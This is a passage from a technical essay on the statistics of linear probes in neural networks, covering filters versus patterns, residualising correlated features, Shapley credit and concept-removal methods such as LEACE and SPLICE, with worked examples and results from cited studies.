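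Fel and colleagues tested the continuum on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, correlates with the type of bird. They trained classifiers on the activations of a frozen vision model, with a penalty for relying on the background, and varied γ to choose the background direction. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. At the least-squares end, this accuracy was about 61% for linear classifiers and 63% for nonlinear ones. It rose quickly with γ, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell again as the direction approached the principal component. The nonlinear classifiers did best near γ = 1.5, where their accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with the difference of means.

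In theory, the pattern should do better than the filter on this test. Changing the background moves the activation along the pattern, so it doesn't affect the output of a classifier whose weights are orthogonal to the pattern. Making the weights orthogonal to the filter doesn't guarantee this.

However, sampling noise may also have worsened the results at the least-squares end. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from a validation set of 512 images, and the activations have 384 coordinates. That ratio alone would give an average variance inflation factor of about 4, even if the coordinates were unrelated. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with more images.

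### Filters for detection

Filters can still be used to detect a concept. Haufe and colleagues contrast brain surgery, where the surgeon needs to know where a function is located, with a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to decode the patient's intentions accurately. Detecting when a language model lies is like the second case, so the detector should cancel noise.

Correcting the difference of means for correlated coordinates, which turns it into a filter, can improve prediction a lot. *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will follow the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or the user when the two conflict. The difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 at its best layer, and the corrected version reached 0.97 at its own best layer. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of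 the prompts reached 0.80, so the uncorrected difference of means was barely better than a baseline that didn't use the activations.

But a filter works well only while the noise keeps the same correlations. Suppose we train the two-channel classifier as before and then apply it to new data with the same class means and variances. If the noise in the two channels is now uncorrelated, the filter's error rate rises from 1% to 12%. If the noise covariance changes from −0.30 to +0.30, the error rate rises to 19%. The difference-of-means classifier has a 7% error rate in all three cases because it ignores channel 2.

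Marks and Tegmark applied the correction when they tested a truth probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset, and used the plain difference of means on other datasets. This seems a sensible default, although the correction may still do better on new data if the main sources of noise stay the same.

### What a pattern mixes in

A pattern leaves out suppressors, but it includes every concept whose labels are correlated with the target. Take the 100 sentences from the first section, in which truth and sentiment have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose truth moves the activation by t in one direction or the other, and sentiment moves it by u:

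activation = (truth × t) + (sentiment × u) + noise

Both concepts are coded as +1 and −1. Among the 50 true sentences, 40 are positive and 10 are negative, so their average sentiment is 0.6, and among the false ones it is −0.6. The difference of means for truth is therefore 2t + 1.2u. The omitted-variable formula also applies here, to an encoding regression that leaves sentiment out. Adding more sentences with the same mixture would make the estimate of 2t + 1.2u more precise but would not remove the 1.2u.

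Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate correlated processes, but they still consider patterns interpretable because the processes are associated in the data. That is a fair defence if we only want to know which coordinates vary with the label, but finding a direction for truth alone would require balancing the sentences or using sentiment labels too.

Patterns also depend on scale. A coordinate with a very large variance can have a large entry even if its correlation with the concept is weak. Using correlations instead of covariances would fix this, but correlations can understate the signal where a distractor adds a lot of variance. In the 64-channel simulation, signal and distractor overlapped in one corner. The covariance with the label recovered the signal there, but the correlation dropped sharply. Across all channels, the covariances matched the true pattern about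 as well as the converted weights did, while the correlations reached only 0.87.

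## What changes when one feature is residualised against the others?

Correlation between features can make probe weights hard to interpret, so we can try removing it before training the probe. If two of the probe's features, such as neurons or sparse autoencoder latents, tend to be active together, we can residualise one on the other. The resulting feature is uncorrelated with the other in the training data. The effect on the weights depends on which features go into the probe.

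In the running example, x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and y = x₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The residuals are r₁ = x₁ − 0.9x₂ and r₂ = x₂ − 0.9x₁, each with variance 0.19. Least squares gives these weights:

| Features in the probe | Weight on x₁ or r₁ | Weight on x₂ or r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| r₁ alone | 1 | (not included) |
| r₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.9 |
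| x₁ and r₂ | 1 | 0 |
| r₁ and r₂ | 5.26 | 4.74 |

The two-feature probes all make the same predictions, because each is the same weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ written differently. They explain 50% of the variance of y, whereas the probe on r₁ alone explains only 9.5%.

### Using only the residual

The slope of y on r₁ alone equals the weight x₁ gets in the joint fit, by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. This holds in every sample, not just on average. If a new set of sentences gives x₁ a joint weight of 1.3, the slope on the residual in that set is also 1.3. Residualising therefore can't make the weight more stable. With 200 examples, its standard error is 0.16 either way.

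If we residualise x₁ but not y, the software reports a larger standard error because the regression counts the part of y that x₂ explains as noise. The error variance rises from 1 to 1.81 and the reported standard error from 0.16 to 0.22, even though the estimated weight varies exactly as much as before. Ding's result for regressions with both residuals also covers standard errors that allow for clusters of related examples, such as many activations from one chain of reasoning. The basic form of these clustered standard errors doesn't need the correction for the number of features.

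Residualising doesn't require labels, so we could estimate the slope of 0.9 from a huge set of unlabelled activations instead of the 200 labelled ones. If r₁ is the only feature in the probe, this makes its weight less stable. Among the 200 labelled examples, r₁ and x₂ now have a small chance correlation, so the slope on r₁ picks up some of what x₂ would have explained. The true standard error rises to 0.22. Putting x₂ back into the regression brings it down to 0.16 again.

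Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, argues that the large standard error is correct, since the sample contains little information about what happens when the two features differ. Vanhove simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations each, with two predictors correlated at 0.98. The estimates of the first predictor's weight varied widely and often had the wrong sign, but their average was correct, and the confidence intervals were wide enough to contain the true weight as often as they should.

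Vanhove endorses three remedies: finding conditions where the correlation is weaker, collecting more data, and adding predictors that explain more of the outcome. For a probe on two latents, the first remedy would mean finding sentences that activate one latent without the other.

### Replacing one feature with its residual

Suppose we replace x₁ with r₁ but keep x₂ in the probe. Since x₁ = r₁ + 0.9x₂, the joint weights change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 0.9. The weight on the residualised feature stays the same, and the weight on x₂ changes to its marginal value.

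*What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* (Wurm and Fisicaro, 2014) shows the same thing with data on sentence reading times. The two predictors, the number of words and the number of new linguistic arguments (roughly, newly mentioned people and things), have a correlation of 0.70. Each predicts reading time by itself, but only the number of words is statistically significant when both are in the regression.

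Wurm and Fisicaro then residualised the number of words on the number of new arguments. The coefficient and standard error for words were identical to those in the ordinary joint regression. The coefficient for new arguments went back to 1.512 seconds, its value with no other predictor in the model. This figure adjusts only for the part of sentence length that is unrelated to new arguments, so, as they put it, "it controls for nothing".

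The standard error for new arguments also fell, from 0.424 in the ordinary joint regression to 0.305, as it does for x₂ in the running example, from 0.16 to 0.07. The two standard errors describe different quantities, so the drop does not show that the instability has been cured. In the running example, 0.16 is the uncertainty about what x₂ adds to x₁, and 0.07 is the uncertainty about how y changes with x₂ overall.

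Regressing y on x₂ alone gives a standard error of 0.077 for the x₂ coefficient, compared with 0.071 when r₁ is also in the regression. Wurm and Fisicaro call the smaller standard error artificial. This is fair if we care about new samples of sentences, because the smaller figure is calculated with the features held fixed and so leaves out the variation in the slope of x₁ on x₂ from one sample to the next.

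Researchers have misread results like these. Wurm and Fisicaro describe a 2012 study by Ambridge and colleagues in which one predictor had coefficients of −0.27, −0.28 and 0.00 in three age groups. After Ambridge's team residualised it and added a second predictor, the coefficients were 0.28, 0.17 and 0.60. The team attributed the change of sign to residualising. But residualising doesn't alter the coefficient of the residualised variable, so the change must have come from adding the second predictor.

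Some researchers residualise only the control variables, against one another. This has no effect on the feature of interest, because the controls still span the same space and so remove the same part of that feature.

### Ridge probes

With a ridge penalty, residualising does change the predictions, because the penalty now applies to different weights. For λ = 0.1 and 200 examples, we can convert each probe back into weights on the original features:

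| Features in the probe | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Standard error for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.09 |
| r₁ and x₂ | 0.66 and 0.23 | 0.11 |
| r₁ and x₂, both standardised | 0.91 and 0.00 | 0.15 |

Anyone who standardises features by habit will get the result in the last row. Standardising r₁ multiplies it by 2.3, which removes the low variance that would have made the penalty shrink its weight more. The penalty then shrinks all the least-squares weights by the same factor, 1/1.1, and the standard error is almost as large as it would be with no penalty. In this set-up, residualising and then standardising makes the probe less stable than leaving the features correlated.

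### Residualising in sequence

With more than two features, one can keep the first, residualise the second on the first, residualise the third on the first two, and so on. This is the Gram-Schmidt procedure, and it makes the features uncorrelated. Each feature then gets the weight it would have in a regression on itself and the features before it, so the first gets its marginal coefficient and the last gets its full partial coefficient.

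The weights therefore depend on the order. In the running example, x₂ has a weight of 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In a list of five features, each can have up to 16 different weights, one for each subset of the other four that might come before it.

The order of residualisation does no harm if the research question determines it. Wurm and Fisicaro speak well of a 2006 study in which Baayen, Feldman and Schreuder asked whether people's ratings of how common a word is add anything to objective measures of its frequency. They residualised the ratings on the objective measures and added the residuals to a model that was otherwise complete. One could similarly ask whether a newly found latent adds anything to the known ones. Without such a question, the order is arbitrary, which makes most of the weights arbitrary too.

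*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies Gram-Schmidt to directions instead of features. It computes a difference-of-means direction for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness), then makes each direction orthogonal to the ones before it. Afterwards, no two directions have a cosine above 0.069 in absolute value, which the paper presents as evidence that the model represents the concepts along nearly orthogonal directions. That doesn't follow, because Gram-Schmidt makes any set of linearly independent directions orthogonal. The cosines from before the procedure would be better evidence. The order of the concepts probably doesn't affect the paper's main results, since its attribution method uses the original difference-of-means directions.

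Orthogonal directions also don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. In the running example, if x₁ and x₂ are two coordinates of an activation, their axes are orthogonal but their values have a correlation of 0.9. In general, the scores along directions u and v have covariance uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be far from zero even when u and v are orthogonal.

Features can also be uncorrelated when their directions are not orthogonal. The features r₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, but their directions, (1, −0.9) and (0, 1), have a cosine of −0.67. A complete set of orthogonal directions has uncorrelated scores only if the directions are eigenvectors of Σ, and we have no reason to expect those eigenvectors to match the concepts we care about. Removing correlation from a probe's features therefore requires their scores on data, not just the angles between directions.

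### Residualising every feature

One could also residualise every feature against all the others and put all the residuals into one probe, which may seem fairer. To find the weights, let r_j be the residual of x_j, d_j its variance and v_j its weight in the probe. By construction, r_j is uncorrelated with every original feature except x_j. Its covariance with x_j is d_j, because x_j is r_j plus a linear combination of the other features.

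Now take the covariance of x_j with the probe's prediction, v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … . Every term vanishes except the one with r_j, which leaves v_j·d_j. The error of the fit is uncorrelated with all the features, so x_j has the same covariance with the prediction as with y. Therefore

v_j = Cov(x_j, y) / d_j

This assumes that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. In the running example, the covariances with y are 1 and 0.9 and both residual variances are 0.19, so the weights are 5.26 and 4.74.

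For features with variance 1, the formula is the marginal coefficient multiplied by the variance inflation factor. So a researcher who residualises every feature to isolate its own contribution, then regresses y on all the residuals together, gets enlarged marginal coefficients. The enlargement is greatest for the features with the least variation independent of the other features. In this example, x₂ adds nothing to the prediction of y once x₁ is included, but its residual gets a weight of 4.74. Regressing y on each residual separately gives the partial coefficients, 1 and 0.

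When each feature is residualised against the others, each residual is uncorrelated with the other original features, but r₁ and r₂ still have a correlation of −0.9 with each other. The variance inflation factors don't change, however many features there are, and here they stay at 5.26.

Residualising every feature can also hide a suppressor. In the two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 2 has no covariance with the label, so its residual gets a weight of 0. But the classifier still depends on channel 2 as much as it did before, because it uses the residual of channel 1, which is x₁ + 2x₂.

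### What a residual measures

Wurm and Fisicaro object to describing a residual as a purified version of the original variable, because it is "simply the errors of prediction". They quote one study that calls a predictor "residual meaningfulness" and then, in the same sentence, "meaningfulness". The same mistake would be easy to make with sparse autoencoder latents, which usually have short labels based on the text that activates them.

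A residual can be very different from the original feature. The correlation between them is √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. In the running example, this correlation is 0.44. The atomic-radius feature in the superconductor data of Sharma and colleagues has a variance inflation factor of about 10,000, so its correlation with its residual would be about 0.01.

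Imagine one latent that is active on mentions of France and another that is active on mentions of Paris, each with the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Each is active on 100 out of 1,000 sentences, and they have a correlation of 0.9:

| Latents active | Number of sentences | Residual of the France latent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 91 | 0.09 |
| Only France | 9 | 0.99 |
| Only Paris | 9 | −0.91 |
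| Neither | 891 | −0.01 |

The residual is close to zero for most sentences about France. It mainly contrasts sentences about France that don't mention Paris with sentences about Paris that don't mention France. About 95% of its variance comes from 18 sentences, so those sentences largely determine its weight. The France latent has the same weight in an ordinary joint fit, which therefore depends on the same few sentences, but residualising makes this visible. One should look at the sentences where the residual is highest and lowest before naming it.

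The residual may also be mostly measurement error. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both noisy measures of the same quantity, which accounts for 90% of the variance of each, and their errors are unrelated, so their correlation is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9x₂ from x₁ removes nearly all of the shared quantity but none of the error in x₁, and it adds most of the error in x₂. The shared quantity then makes up less than 5% of the variance of r₁. If two latents represent overlapping versions of one concept, residualising one against the other could remove the concept and leave only what is specific to each latent.

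### Credit for shared variation

All these procedures raise the question of how to credit variation that the features share. We can measure the shared part by comparing how much of the variance of y different probes explain. In the running example, x₁ alone explains 50%, x₂ alone 40.5%, and both together 50%. So 9.5 percentage points are unique to x₁, none are unique to x₂, and 40.5 are shared.

Wurm and Fisicaro draw this as overlapping circles. The weights in a joint fit depend only on each feature's unique part, so neither feature gets credit for the overlap. Residualising one feature against the other gives all the credit for the overlap to the feature left unchanged.

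The circles are a helpful picture except when there is a suppressor. In the two-channel example, channel 1 explains 69% of the variance of the label, channel 2 explains 0%, and together they explain 84%. The unique parts are 84 points for channel 1 and 15 for channel 2 (after rounding), which add up to more than the total, so the overlap would have to be about −15 points.

A common compromise is to average over orders. We add the features to the probe one at a time, record how much each one raises the explained variance, and repeat for every order. A feature's average increase is its Shapley value. These values add up to the total explained variance, and in least squares they can't be negative because adding a feature never makes the fit worse. In the running example, x₁ gets (50 + 9.5)/2 = 29.75 points and x₂ gets (40.5 + 0)/2 = 20.25 points.

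So x₂ gets two-fifths of the credit although y depends only on x₁. That split is reasonable if credit is for carrying information about y, since x₂ predicts y well by itself, but misleading if credit should go to the features that a good probe needs.

The averages also depend on which features are in the list. If we add an exact copy of x₂, the credit for x₁ falls to 23 points, and x₂ and its copy get 13.5 points each. Together they now have more credit than x₁, although the copy adds no information. This is a concern for sparse autoencoders, where a larger dictionary may split one latent into several similar ones.

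### Can any ranking of correlated features be reliable?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method of ranking correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it orders features by their importance in that model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties.

The proof is short. Suppose one trained model gives x₁ more importance than x₂ and another gives x₂ more. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

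The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption that retraining can produce two models that disagree. Retraining a ridge-penalised probe to convergence on fixed data always produces the same model, because there is only one solution. Caraker and colleagues list this kind of case as an exception, along with uncorrelated features and training methods with a built-in preference among features.

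The assumption is more plausible if we retrain on new sentences, but then it matters how often the models rank the features differently. In the running example, with normal noise and 200 examples per sample, x₂ gets a larger weight than x₁ in fewer than one in 1,000 samples, and more data would make this rarer. The theorem still technically applies, but the ranking is reliable in practice.

If y were ½x₁ + ½x₂ + noise instead, each feature would rank first in half of the samples, whatever the sample size. Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of correlated pairs as a coin flip, but this is true only when the two features are equally important in the population, in which case the correct answer is a tie.

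Their experiments also show that the size of the difference between the features' effects matters, but not how much it matters. They retrained gradient-boosted trees with different random seeds on two features with a correlation of 0.9. When the effects differed by 0.2, retraining reversed the features' ranking 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another. Neither set shows reversals when the effects differ by 1, as they do in the running example.

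The paper's assumption that the lasso always keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group also needs some caution. In the earlier example with two equal weights and a correlation of 0.9, the lasso kept both features in more than 99% of samples.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of many retrained models and reporting a tie where the averages don't clearly differ. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For a ridge-penalised probe, each of the 25 fits would need different training sentences. Averaging would then reduce sampling noise but wouldn't remove a suppressor's weight.

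## Can a probe be made to hold a second, correlated concept fixed?

Residualising features against one another adjusts each feature for the other features, but often we want to adjust for a concept instead. For example, a truth probe should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in sentiment, which requires adjusting for sentiment itself. An ordinary probe doesn't do this because sentiment is not among its predictors.

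### Two concepts in two coordinates

Suppose two concepts, z₁ and z₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Each has its own coordinate, with independent noise of variance 1:

h₁ = z₁ + noise

h₂ = z₂ + noise

Both coordinates then have variance 2, and their covariance is 0.6. Their covariances with z₁ are 1 and 0.6, so the best linear probe for z₁ has the weights

w₁ = (2 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (2² − 0.6²) = 0.45

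w₂ = (2 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / (2² − 0.6²) = 0.16

If z₂ rises by 1 while z₁ stays the same, the score rises by 0.16, which is 37% of the effect of an equal rise in z₁.

As in the earlier example with 100 sentences, the second feature gets weight only because the first is noisy. With much more noise, the effect of z₂ would approach 60% of the effect of z₁.

Suppose we know z₂ for every example and residualise both coordinates on it. This leaves h₁ − 0.6z₂ and h₂ − z₂. The second is pure noise, so it gets no weight. The first has a covariance of 0.64 with z₁ and a variance of 1.64, so its weight is 0.39. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, 0.39 and 0 are also the weights that h₁ and h₂ would get if we added z₂ to the regression as a third predictor.

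The effect of these weights depends on which activations we apply them to. On the raw activations, the score is 0.39h₁, which doesn't change with z₂ when z₁ is fixed. On the residualised activations, the score is 0.39(h₁ − 0.6z₂). This second score is uncorrelated with z₂ overall, but when z₁ is fixed, it falls by 0.23 for each increase of 1 in z₂.

If a score is a·z₁ + b·z₂ + noise, its covariance with z₂ is 0.6a + b, which is zero only if b = −0.6a. So when two concepts are correlated, any score that tracks one of them can't be both uncorrelated with the other and unaffected by it.

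### Fitting both labels at once

An encoding regression can adjust for a concept directly, because the concept labels are its predictors. Let the labels be +1 or −1 with a correlation of 0.6, and let

activation = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + noise

As we saw for truth and sentiment, half the difference of means for z₁ is then v₁ + 0.6v₂. Regressing the activations on both labels recovers v₁ (up to sampling error). By the theorem, this is the slope of the activations on the residual label z₁ − 0.6z₂. For the 100 sentences about truth and sentiment, the residual label is:

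| Sentences | Number | Residual truth label |
|---|---|---|
| True and positive | 40 | 0.4 |
| True and negative | 10 | 1.6 |
| False and positive | 10 | −1.6 |
| False and negative | 40 | −0.4 |

The 20 sentences where truth and sentiment disagree account for 80% of the residual's variance. They largely determine the estimate of v₁, so collecting more of them would be worthwhile. Without them, we could only estimate the sum v₁ + v₂.

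The regression also assumes that truth moves the activation in the same direction whatever the sentiment. This assumption fails for truth and negation, so Bürger and colleagues fitted a second truth direction that reverses between affirmative and negated statements. Their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

A balanced design can hold the second concept fixed without a regression. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact as a true and a false statement, each in affirmative and negated form. It subtracts the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones, separately for affirmative and negated statements. Adding the two differences gives the general truth direction, and subtracting one from the other gives the polarity-dependent direction.

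*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the share of truth-related variance each of these directions explains depends on the layer. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explains about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. An adjustment for negation at one layer may therefore be wrong for another.

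The regression is easy to run in the wrong direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the method of Bürger and colleagues as an algorithm, but its least-squares step predicts the truth label from the activations. That is an ordinary probe, so it doesn't adjust truth for polarity.

### Removing the nuisance from the activations

We can also edit the activations to remove the nuisance concept and then train any probe on the result. If we know the nuisance label of every example, the simplest edit is to regress each coordinate on that label and keep the residuals. The residuals have no covariance with the label and, among edits that achieve this, stay closest to the original activations in mean squared distance. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* covers this case.

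However, this edit requires the nuisance label of every new example too, which a deployed probe usually won't have. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that needs labels only for fitting. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at a label exactly when every activation coordinate has zero covariance with that label. They then find the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

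LEACE first whitens the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the nuisance label, and finally reverses the whitening.

For a single nuisance label, this is equivalent to training a least-squares probe for that label and residualising the activations on the probe's prediction. The probe's error is uncorrelated with every coordinate, so each coordinate has the same covariance with the prediction as with the label. Removing the covariance with the prediction therefore removes the covariance with the label.

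In the example with two coordinates, the probe for z₂ is 0.16h₁ + 0.45h₂. After LEACE, the coordinates become 0.82 and −0.30 times the same quantity, h₁ − 0.6h₂. The edit has used up one of the two dimensions, and any probe for z₁ now has to use what remains:

| Score for z₁ | R² for z₁ | Correlation with z₂ | Effect of z₂ at fixed z₁ ÷ effect of z₁ at fixed z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
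| Residualised on known z₂ | 0.25 | 0 | −0.60 |
| The same weights on raw activations | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Probe after LEACE | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 |

Both edits make the score uncorrelated with z₂, but neither holds z₂ fixed, and both lose more than half of the ordinary probe's R². The probe in the third row does hold z₂ fixed and loses only 0.05 in R², but this depends on the two concepts having separate directions.

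Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158.

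The gap can return because it is measured between men and women in the same profession. LEACE only guarantees that gender has no covariance with the representation across all professions together, so a refitted classifier's predictions may still depend on gender within a profession.

### Keeping what the target needs

When the target and nuisance concepts are correlated, removing the nuisance also removes part of the target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, which adds a condition to LEACE. LEACE requires the edited activations to have zero covariance with the nuisance label, and SPLICE also requires their covariance with the target label to stay the same as before the edit.

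In our example, SPLICE turns the coordinates into 1.56(h₁ − 0.6h₂) and 0.94(h₁ − 0.6h₂). LEACE also produced multiples of h₁ − 0.6h₂, so a least-squares probe makes identical predictions after either edit. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided the probe has no penalty and its loss has a unique minimum. SPLICE can therefore help only if the probe has a penalty, or if the edited activations go into a later part of the network that is not retrained.

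SPLICE changes the activations more than LEACE does, with a mean squared change of 6.6 compared with 2.5. The total variance of the original activations is 4. SPLICE has to stretch what remains to restore the lost covariance. The stretch factor is 1/(1 − 0.6²), or 1.56, and it would be 5.3 if the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Holstege and colleagues tested both methods on professions in three Llama models. Each profession has a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They removed the stereotype score from the last layer, then regressed the log-odds that the model continues with "he" rather than "she" on both scores together. The results for two of the models show how much one extra unit of each score multiplies those odds:

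| Model and edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE keeps more of the factual association than LEACE. In Llama 2 7B, it makes that association much stronger than it was originally, which might be due to the stretching.

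In the stereotype column, a multiplier of 1 would mean that stereotypes make no difference at a fixed factual score. After the edits, every multiplier is below 1, including those for the third model and for an older removal method, so the models now lean slightly against the stereotype. We would expect this from the formula b = −0.6a if the two scores are positively correlated, since all these methods aim for zero overall covariance.

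SPLICE also did better than LEACE when Holstege and colleagues refitted a ridge-penalised classifier on data where target and nuisance were strongly correlated, then tested it on data where they weren't. But the researchers say that they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE, and that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

### Removing the partial direction instead

A probe's score doesn't respond to z₂ at fixed z₁ if its weights are orthogonal to v₂, the partial coefficient of z₂ in the encoding regression. LEACE instead makes the weights orthogonal to the covariance of the activations with z₂. For unit-variance concepts with correlation 0.6, this covariance is v₂ + 0.6v₁, which includes a multiple of the target's own direction, v₁.

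In the two-coordinate example, v₂ points along h₂. Removing that direction leaves h₁, the score in the third row of the table. This works well because v₁ and v₂ are at right angles. When they overlap, removing v₂ also removes part of v₁, so the probe predicts z₁ less accurately, even if the labels are perfectly balanced. For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, v₁ and v₂ have length 1, and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. If the cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.6, making the probe orthogonal to v₂ lowers its R² for z₁ from 0.45 to 0.39. If the cosine is 0.95, the R² falls from 0.35 to 0.09.

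Overlap also makes it risky to train a probe on residualised activations and then apply it to raw ones. With a cosine of 0.6 and balanced labels, an ordinary probe's response to z₂ is 37% of its response to z₁. For a probe trained on activations residualised on z₂, the figure is 60%. The ordinary probe learns to cancel some of the variation due to z₂, but residualising removes that variation from the training data, so the other probe does not learn to cancel it.

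### Equal accuracy, different sensitivity

Accuracy on the usual test data doesn't show whether a truth probe also responds to a nuisance concept such as sentiment. If truth and sentiment are each coded as 0 or 1, the scores "truth" and "truth + ½ sentiment" both rank every true sentence above every false one. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes this point and then measures how much real probes differ.

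Klein used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance concepts. For each pair, Klein trained probes at seven layers using several methods, including differences of means and logistic regression with a range of ridge penalties. In the most correlated training sets, the nuisance label matched the target label in 90% of examples, a correlation of 0.8.

To measure sensitivity, Klein used pairs of texts in which an edit changed only the nuisance, such as a biography with the pronouns and first name swapped. The measure is the average shift in the score divided by the gap between the two target classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. These are the ranges among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe:

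| Target and nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service; opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review; words of negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review; first-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In three of the four settings, equally accurate probes could differ several-fold in sensitivity. In the negation setting, all the probes were only weakly sensitive. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

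The two sets of results on product reviews suggest that the training data matter more than normal language use. Negation is ordinarily more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein imposed the same correlation in training, the probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation.

With uncorrelated training labels, most of the systematic sensitivity disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews, where some Qwen probes still had a sensitivity of 0.28. The directions for service and food overlap in those reviews, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. In a simulation with uncorrelated labels, Klein found that more overlap greatly increased sensitivity but changed accuracy by at most 0.03 for standard probes. Balancing the labels therefore doesn't remove the sensitivity caused by overlapping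 directions.

Klein also trained probes after removing the mean differences due to the nuisance within each target class, which is close to removing v₂. For Qwen, this reduced sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first-person words, with almost no loss of accuracy. One likely reason sensitivity didn't reach zero is that the estimated direction is noisy, since with 2,000 training texts and 90% agreement, each target class has only about 100 texts in which the nuisance disagrees with the target.

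Another approach is to choose among probes by their accuracy on development examples where target and nuisance disagree. When the candidates included probes with the nuisance removed, this lowered sensitivity in every setting, for example from 0.69 to 0.34 for Qwen on restaurant reviews. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. Klein warns that this criterion is only a stress test, because a probe that predicted the opposite of the nuisance label would get a perfect score on those examples. The criterion could therefore favour an overcorrected probe, although the selected probes showed no clear sign of this.

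The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than the general pattern. Two language models judged whether each edit had changed only the nuisance, and they often disagreed. Only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits passed both judges, but the ranking of probes by sensitivity was similar with and without this filter.

### Removing composition from models of molecules

In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, the nuisance is a molecule's composition, which is known exactly from its formula. Nuisance labels are rarely this reliable. The study describes the composition of each of 2,000 small molecules with six numbers: the shares of five elements and the total number of atoms. It residualises each network's activations on these numbers and trains ridge probes on the residuals.

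For the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property, composition alone explains 39% of the variance. A linear probe on the residuals can't recover that share, so its R² can be at most 0.61. Across ten models, the probes' R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The training target made a large difference. The probe on PaiNN reached 0.53 when the model was trained on the gap itself, but only 0.31 when it was trained on energy.

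The more the target overlaps with the nuisance, the less there is left to measure. Composition explains 87% of the variance of another property, polarisability, and all the models scored below 0.09 on it. The models may still represent polarisability well, because a probe on the residuals is scored only on the part that composition doesn't predict.

Probes of language models can have the same problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports that a linear probe in Pythia-1B predicts a token's log-probability given the previous two tokens with an R² of 0.76. The R² drops to 0.18 when the target is only what the earlier of the two adds.

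The molecule study checks its method on isomers, which have the same formula but different structures. A classifier used the difference between two isomers' residualised activations to predict which has the larger gap, and it was right 94.6% of the time for PaiNN. This is good evidence that the activations contain structural information, but it doesn't test the residualising. Two isomers have the same composition, so the regression subtracts the same vector from both and leaves their difference unchanged.

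A comparison with LEACE is more informative. Both methods ranked the models identically for three of four properties, and their R² values for the gap differed by 0.012 on average. With six nuisance variables and at least 128 coordinates, the choice of removal method seems to matter little.

### Residualising outside cross-validation

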